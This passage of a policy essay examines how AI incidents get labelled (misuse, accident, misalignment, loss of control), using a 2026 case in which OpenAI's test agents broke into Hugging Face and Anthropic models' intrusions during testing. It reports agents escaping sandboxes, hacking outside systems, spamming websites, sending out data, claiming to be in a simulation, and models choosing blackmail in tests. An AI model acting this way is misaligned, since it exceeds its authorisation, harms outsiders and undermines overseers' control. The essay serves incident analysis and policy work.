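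Some warnings from tests have proved useful. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* matches the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to warning signs that researchers had already described. Such matches are easy to find afterwards, and a fair assessment would also count the warnings that came to nothing. Anthropic's case is more specific because, before its models' intrusions came to light, it had published milder examples of the same two problems, recklessness and biased reasoning. Its tests had found the right kind of fault but hadn't shown how serious it could become.

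Models can't reliably tell stories from reality, so it is less reassuring that a model in a staged test may only be playing along with a story. During one of the real intrusions, Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic at first took those statements as the model's belief and later decided that it shouldn't have. For the same reason, Claude's higher blackmail rate when it stated that the situation was real doesn't prove that it believed this.

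### Recording tests as hazards

A database could record test results as hazards, which would preserve the warnings without inflating the incident count. Wei and Heim suggest that hazards may need their own reporting channel, because only experts or *red-teamers* (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) can discover some of them. A separate channel would also keep large numbers of minor test failures away from the staff who handle injuries.

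CSET's second coding scheme, set out in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, already has some of the necessary fields, with questions about whether an event was a test, who ran it, and whether conditions were controlled or operational. But the definition for developers' tests in operational conditions contradicts itself, because it has coders answer both "yes" and "no" if the conditions were controlled.

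For the blackmail experiments, a good hazard entry would include:

- the instructions and the options the model had;
- whether the testers were trying to provoke the behaviour;
- the number of runs and the rate for each model version;
- whether later versions still behave this way;
- whether the model could reach any real person or outside system.

Each experiment should have one entry, however many times researchers repeat it, and the field for affected people should stay empty if the characters are fictional. If a similar event later happened in real use, editors could link the two entries. Over time, the links would show which kinds of test give useful warnings.

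### When a test affects an outsider

Once a test affects somebody outside it, it should no longer count only as a hazard. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1627* (2026) both treat Anthropic tests that reached real organisations as incidents. The database's *Incident 1633* also treats AISI's July test as an incident, even though AISI found no resulting harm. That fits the guide's rule on near misses, because a volunteer outside the test refused the malicious code.

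The public page for that incident correctly states in its description that AISI identified no real-world harm, but a standard sentence further down misleadingly lists software developers and GitHub users among those the system "harmed". The underlying field covers people who were harmed or nearly harmed, but the sentence omits "nearly harmed".

Such a test could have an incident entry for what happened to the outsider and a linked hazard entry for what it revealed about the model. The testers also have duties beyond recording the event. AISI stopped the related tests, notified GitHub and other affected parties, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents left behind. It also published an account and announced plans for an independent review by METR. These steps are a reasonable minimum, since the victims may not know that a test took place.

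Testers should also search their older records. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three intrusions but missed a fourth from January 2026. Staff found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR, so Anthropic could not have told the victims until about seven months after the intrusion.

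## What changes when an incident is misfiled

Porcaro recounts in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (2026) that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised that the intruder was its own test. OpenAI's admission showed that there was no outside criminal to find, but people still disagree about what to call the break-in. The label affects who has to pay, what companies change afterwards and how common people think such events are.

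### Do "rogue" and "misaligned" protect the company?

AI companies tend to describe the July incident as the work of "rogue", "autonomous" or "misaligned" agents. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, think this wording is wrong and gets in the way of investigations. Their essay accompanies a report from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

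1. A model has no intent, knowledge or agency of its own. Its outputs result from processes and decisions that people control.
2. This is still true of agents that take long series of actions without approval, because OpenAI's decision-makers set the goals and the limits.
3. Those people had several warnings and could have acted on them. No evidence suggests that anyone would have been unable to control the agents.
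4. An investigator who starts with the model's behaviour makes the event look new and hard to foresee, which is the company's best defence.
5. Investigators should therefore start with what the company decided, and treat the incident as a conventional failure of safeguards.

The third step has the most evidence. Nguyen and colleagues list each time staff saw a problem and carried on during the 64 days from 26 May, when a team noticed the message board, to 29 July, when OpenAI found the last running version of the model. Parts of this timeline are unfair to OpenAI. The company had completely blocked the test by 20 July, so the last nine days concern other uses of the model. The timeline also puts about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages under the 27 June alert, although METR's figures describe a board that agents set up after the 7 July restart. Staff therefore had less evidence in June than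 a reader would think. But that doesn't excuse restarting two days after responders had found an administrator-level compromise.

The argument would hold with a weaker first step. A dog's owner who leaves the gate open is responsible for the bite, whatever the dog intended. In METR's transcripts, agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI's responsibility is the same whether those statements show knowledge or are just text.

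The fourth step is less convincing for "misaligned" than for "rogue". OpenAI trained the model and found in its own review that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they weren't supposed to touch, so misalignment in that sense is a fault in something OpenAI made. "Rogue" is worse because it suggests that the agents broke away from a company that had done its job.

Nguyen and colleagues argue more convincingly that companies use the vocabulary loosely. OpenAI also called its agents' occupation of a German wiki a "misalignment", as Collins reports in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (2026). Investigators can't learn much about who approved what from a term that covers both forum posts and a break-in.

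However, staff decisions are only part of the explanation. Even companies with better-run tests have reason to worry, because AISI saw models from both OpenAI and Anthropic go out of bounds, and Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations during the company's own tests. In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, Professor Justin Cappos explains that models will pursue a goal by any available means unless their training explicitly teaches them otherwise, and that competition gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls unilaterally.

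It is still unclear how widely models share this tendency. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, contrasts the break-in with a case in which Claude escaped a sandbox because a simulated user had told it to, but did not go on to hack anyone outside. That contrast looks weaker now that Anthropic has disclosed real intrusions. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, pointed out that the other large developers' silence doesn't necessarily mean they have had no similar events.

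Treating the incident as an operational failure can also suit the company, because it can then fix the faults and resume testing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI thought its problem was "mostly prosaic", and that its report quoted almost none of the models' or employees' reasoning. An investigator who looked only at managers' mistakes might approve a restart with a model that will find the next gap in the safeguards, though looking only at the model might excuse the managers.

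### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances, because the state had concluded that SB 53 didn't cover the event. A public nuisance endangers or obstructs a whole community, as when a factory pollutes a river.

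Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure test environments but knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate versions of either. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The state's case depends much more on whether OpenAI should have seen the attack coming than on whether it was misuse, an accident or loss of control, because the state doesn't have to show that anyone wanted the attack. Bonta dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". But one reason he gives is that OpenAI knew its models behave unpredictably and can take destructive and deceptive actions to complete a task. The two accounts that Nguyen and colleagues contrast therefore support each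 other here, because a company that knows its models look for ways out has less excuse for a weak test environment.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. He also cited the reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for spotting misaligned behaviour. His first point is a somewhat reasonable complaint about fairness, since a company that discloses less is harder to sue. But it may also support the charge that the problem was foreseeable, because OpenAI had even more reason to expect the problem if every major laboratory had found it.

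Bonta rejects the word "rogue" but uses "loss of control" freely. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. This became "80 known incidents" in the press statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Probably none of them would count as loss of control under Bengio and colleagues' strict definition. Outsiders can't check because, according to the state, OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Anyone using the figure to estimate how often AI escapes control should first find out what OpenAI was counting.

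Small errors in description matter too. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI was testing the model internally and never released it. Lawyers in Europe are arguing over the difference between internal testing and release.

### Who pays the victim?

One writer quoted by KQED thought that if people had done what OpenAI's agents did, the authorities would probably treat it as cyber-espionage and seek an indictment or sanctions. Criminal law of that kind applies to people who meant to break in, and nobody seems to have meant to here. Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and it had never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

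Some members of Congress want to make developers liable in such cases. The draft SAFE AI Act would do so when a model takes unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The Hugging Face case closely fits that description, even though it has no agreed label. The act is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, to help outsiders sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

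A rule about "unintended" actions would give companies a new reason to argue over labels. A developer would benefit from showing that a customer wanted the harm, because the event would then count as misuse and might fall outside the rule. A case in which an extortionist's agent destroys data against the extortionist's wishes would be harder to classify. The extortionist intended some harm but not the data loss, and the developer intended neither, so a court would have to decide whose intention counts.

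Porcaro would avoid much of this by treating advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity. American courts have long applied that idea to work such as blasting with explosives, where whoever does the work pays for the damage even if they took every reasonable precaution. The argument for extending it to AI is that no precaution can eliminate the risk to other people's computers. Hugging Face wouldn't have to prove that OpenAI was careless, and OpenAI could no longer avoid paying by calling the damage an accident. But a careful laboratory would owe as much as a careless one for the same damage, so courts or regulators would still need another way to punish carelessness.

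Companies' own safety promises can also depend on a label. In July, Fortune (2026) asked whether the models had reached "critical", a threshold in OpenAI's risk policy. One expert thought they had, on a plain reading of the policy. But the threshold requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", which leaves room for dispute, and OpenAI didn't answer the question.

### Each label brings its own repair

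Reports of harmful AI incidents have surged. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) attributes the failure to prevent them to a limited understanding of how the harm happens. People who misunderstand the cause of an incident will usually choose the wrong fix.

| Label | Usual response | What can go wrong if the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Ban accounts, restrict access, call the police | Police look for a culprit who doesn't exist, and filters block defenders |
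| Accident | Repair permissions, tasks and barriers | An agent that looks for ways round barriers finds another one |
| Misalignment | Retrain the model and change what training rewards | The bad permission or the criminal customer is still there |
| Loss of control | Cut off computing power and networks | People lose services they need over a fault that a smaller repair would have fixed |

In early July, OpenAI's staff tried the kind of repair that suits an accident. They rebuilt the compromised package service and restarted the tests, but agents were back on the internet within about a day. The repair addressed known weaknesses in the service, but not the impossible tasks or the models' tendency to treat every barrier as a problem to solve.

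The opposite mistake would be to retrain the model behind Replit's coding agent while leaving the agent with access to live data. Retraining is slow and its results are uncertain.

OpenAI changed how it labeled the break-in during the summer. It writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in "primarily as a security issue" and later as the result of misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks. By September, the company was also searching its records for a wider range of conduct. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) lists the kinds of activity the company found, including bypassed access controls, the use of exposed credentials, and "agent spam", OpenAI's name for agents posting on other people's websites.

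A security team looking for break-ins could easily have ignored the spam, because posting on an open website doesn't require breaking in. OpenAI also found that agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. The company might have found all this under the old label, especially with several governments asking questions, but the new label gave staff a reason to look.

### Circuit breakers or escalation?

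Misfiling would be most dangerous in a severe loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, uses the strict definition of loss of control from Bengio and colleagues. The paper's plan covers events from which people can recover only at extreme cost. For events from which they cannot recover, Gruetzemacher recommends prevention, such as physical controls that let people shut down energy systems.

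For accidental loss of control, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers. These are automatic cut-offs that people install in advance and can reset quickly, like a trading halt on a stock exchange or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. They suit accidents because breaking the connection between systems stops a runaway interaction between them. An adversarial system adapts to whatever people try, so officials would authorise stronger measures in stages and keep them in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

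| Severity | Accidental: circuit breakers | Adversarial: escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, other AI systems deployed against it |
| Class 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
| Class 2 | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutdown of power and production, even with catastrophic side effects |

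Whether the incident is an accident or involves an adversarial system, responders would first contain the system, then remove the threat, and only then relax any measure. If officials mistook an adversarial system for an accident, they might reset the breaker while dormant copies survived on other machines. If they mistook an accident for an adversary, they could spend hours seeking authority for each step while the failure continued at machine speed. At Class 2, they might cut off people's electricity over a fault that a cheap switch could have stopped.

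The July incident was far too small for this framework, but OpenAI made the first mistake on a small scale, because the access material its earlier agents had left behind still worked on 19 July.

Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the plan, although responders would need both to tell whether they face an accident or an adversary. An incident can also involve both. Responders may be able to avoid part of this problem, because they need a diagnosis to reset a breaker but not to trip it. A company could let the breaker trip on any runaway behaviour, then treat the system as adversarial until responders found evidence in the logs that it wasn't. Outages after ordinary faults would last longer, which a test environment could easily tolerate but a hospital or a power grid might not.

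### When other governments need to know

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. The possible results are *escalate* (governments need to coordinate), *alert* (they should share information or offer help) and *discard*. When the researchers applied the criteria to ten cases, five came out as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. A state-sponsored espionage campaign that used AI triggered immediate escalation, while a case of strategic misalignment by an autonomous agent produced only an alert.

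An official can apply several of the criteria without knowing who or what caused the incident, because they concern how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders and whether anyone can reverse it. Two other criteria depend more on the incident being labelled correctly.

One rule requires immediate escalation, even before harm is confirmed, when an incident involves help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights or loss of developer control. An official who filed the Hugging Face break-in as a loss of developer control would have to escalate it. If it were filed as an accident, it would probably lead to an alert at most, because the damage was limited.

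The other allows officials to assess small incidents together if they share a root cause, an idea that Gomez and colleagues take partly from the EU's rules for financial firms. Suppose one record lists the German wiki as misalignment, another OpenAI's activity at RubyGems as ordinary use, and a third Hugging Face as a security breach. Each entry is defensible, but nobody searching for a common cause would find all three, and together they may deserve a stronger response than any one of them.

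Gomez and colleagues call the wider problem a dependency chain, in which officials need data to define a category usefully and need a defined category before they can apply a threshold. Labels come between the data and the thresholds, so improving the thresholds can't make up for bad labels.

### How a few errors swamp a rare category

The same rate of error does far more damage to a rare category than to a common one. In the illustration below, which doesn't use measured figures, a register holds 1,000 incidents, and 10 of them are truly losses of control. A coder correctly labels 60% of those 10 and wrongly gives the label to 2% of the other 990:

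- Correct entries: 0.60 × 10 = 6
- Wrong entries: 0.02 × 990 = 19.8
- Total recorded: about 26
- Share that is wrong: 19.8 ÷ 25.8 ≈ 77%

The register lists more than two and a half times as many losses of control as occurred, even though the coder missed four real ones. If 400 of the 1,000 incidents were misuse and the coder made errors at the same rates, the misuse category would be much more accurate.

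| | Loss of control | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 10 | 400 |
| Correctly labelled | 6 | 240 |
| Wrongly added | About 20 | 12 |
| Total recorded | About 26 | 252 |
| Share of the total that is wrong | About 77% | About 5% |

The misuse total is too low, but nearly every incident counted in it was misuse. Most of the loss-of-control entries are right only if the coder mislabels fewer than about 0.6% of the other incidents (6 ÷ 990) as loss of control, and few people classify incidents that accurately from newspaper reports.

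Misfiling also distorts trends. If true losses of control doubled to 20 the following year, in a register of the same size, the coder would record 12 real ones and 19.6 false ones, or about 32. The recorded count would rise by only 22%.

The coder could also make the opposite error, never adding a false loss of control but filing 8 of the 10 true ones as misuse because the victims saw only stolen credentials and an unknown intruder. The register would then show 2 losses of control, which is 80% too few, while misuse would rise only 2%, from 400 to 408, and an analyst checking the misuse total would notice nothing odd. If developers later got better at recognising their own agents, and the coder misfiled only 4 of 10, the recorded number would rise from 2 to 6. Headlines could report that losses of control had tripled that year, even though only the filing had changed.

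Both undercounts and overcounts happen in practice. Hugging Face's case was an undercount for five days because it looked like misuse. California's figure of 80 may be an overcount, at least under a strict definition. Nobody has properly measured either error rate for loss of control, and the pilot study of the MIT coding tool included only two incidents about system failures of any kind.

Some events also never reach a coder. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) warned that laboratories may not report every incident they identify, and quoted an OpenAI employee who had told TIME that related incidents had "been happening for a while". A low count or a sudden rise in recorded incidents is therefore weak evidence of how large the danger is or whether it has grown.

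The two errors also need different checks. A reviewer can remove the false entries in the first example by rereading 26 files, but finding the four missing cases requires searching the other 974. A random sample of 100 would have only about a one-in-three chance of including any of the four. Rereading the misuse cases in which nobody identified the operator would be more efficient, since a runaway agent is most likely to be misfiled there.

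### Better ways to sort

The simplest proposal is to allow several labels per incident. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* does something similar for companies' internal use of AI. It lets a company trace a harmful outcome to either or both of two threat vectors. An editor could likewise file the Hugging Face break-in under both accident and misalignment. Allowing several labels helps when the coder knows the facts but would otherwise have to pick one label, not when the coder has the facts wrong. A company or its critics can also still quote whichever label suits them.

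Recording intent, authorisation and control in separate fields would leave less to argue about. For the break-in, the fields would show that no person sought the harm, that the agents exceeded their instructions, and that OpenAI could have stopped them but didn't know for days that it needed to. These entries would have stayed the same when OpenAI, having first described the break-in as a security issue, later called it misalignment.

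*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) already coded real cases in a similar way. It recorded the type of failure, the harm and the people affected separately for 499 reported incidents, which showed which failures, harms and affected groups tended to occur together. However, a coder who fills in three fields can make a mistake in any of them.

On 16 July, all three entries for Hugging Face would have been "unknown". A provisional label such as "suspected misuse, operator unidentified" would have been accurate that day. Editors could have replaced it on 21 July, when OpenAI attributed the break-in to a combination of its own models (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

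Gomez and colleagues already attach confidence levels to whether AI caused an incident, and a register could do the same for intent and control. The AI Incident Database marks its MIT labels as "Machine-Classified", as in Incident 1238, which the software filed under cyberattacks and weapons. This tells readers that software chose the label, but not how confident the classification is. Provisional labels also need a review date so that they don't become permanent through neglect.

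None of these proposals produces new evidence. To get it, investigators have to read the operator's logs and question its staff. A government might not be able to do that for 1,000 incidents a year, but it could probably do it for the 26 in the rare category, plus the unexplained misuse cases.

Investigators would need more power than OpenAI gave METR. They would also benefit from hearing from many sources, because different people hold different parts of the evidence. In the July case, OpenAI had the agents' reasoning and Hugging Face had the record of what the agents did to its machines. Wei and Heim point out in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that America's aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes, for pilots, technicians, air traffic controllers and others.

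Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because people are less willing to report their own mistakes if the regulator may fine them. They suggest that governments might need a separate system for each. International aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. Nguyen and colleagues would object that OpenAI's managers are the people who most need to answer questions. California's experience with its subpoenas suggests that a company facing penalties will hand over as little as it can.

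A government could let safety investigators see everything and leave prosecutors and regulators to gather their own evidence. It would then have to decide whether courts could use what engineers told the safety investigators. If courts could use those statements, engineers would have reason to say less, but if they couldn't, the state might know exactly who had ignored an alert and still have to prove it from other evidence.
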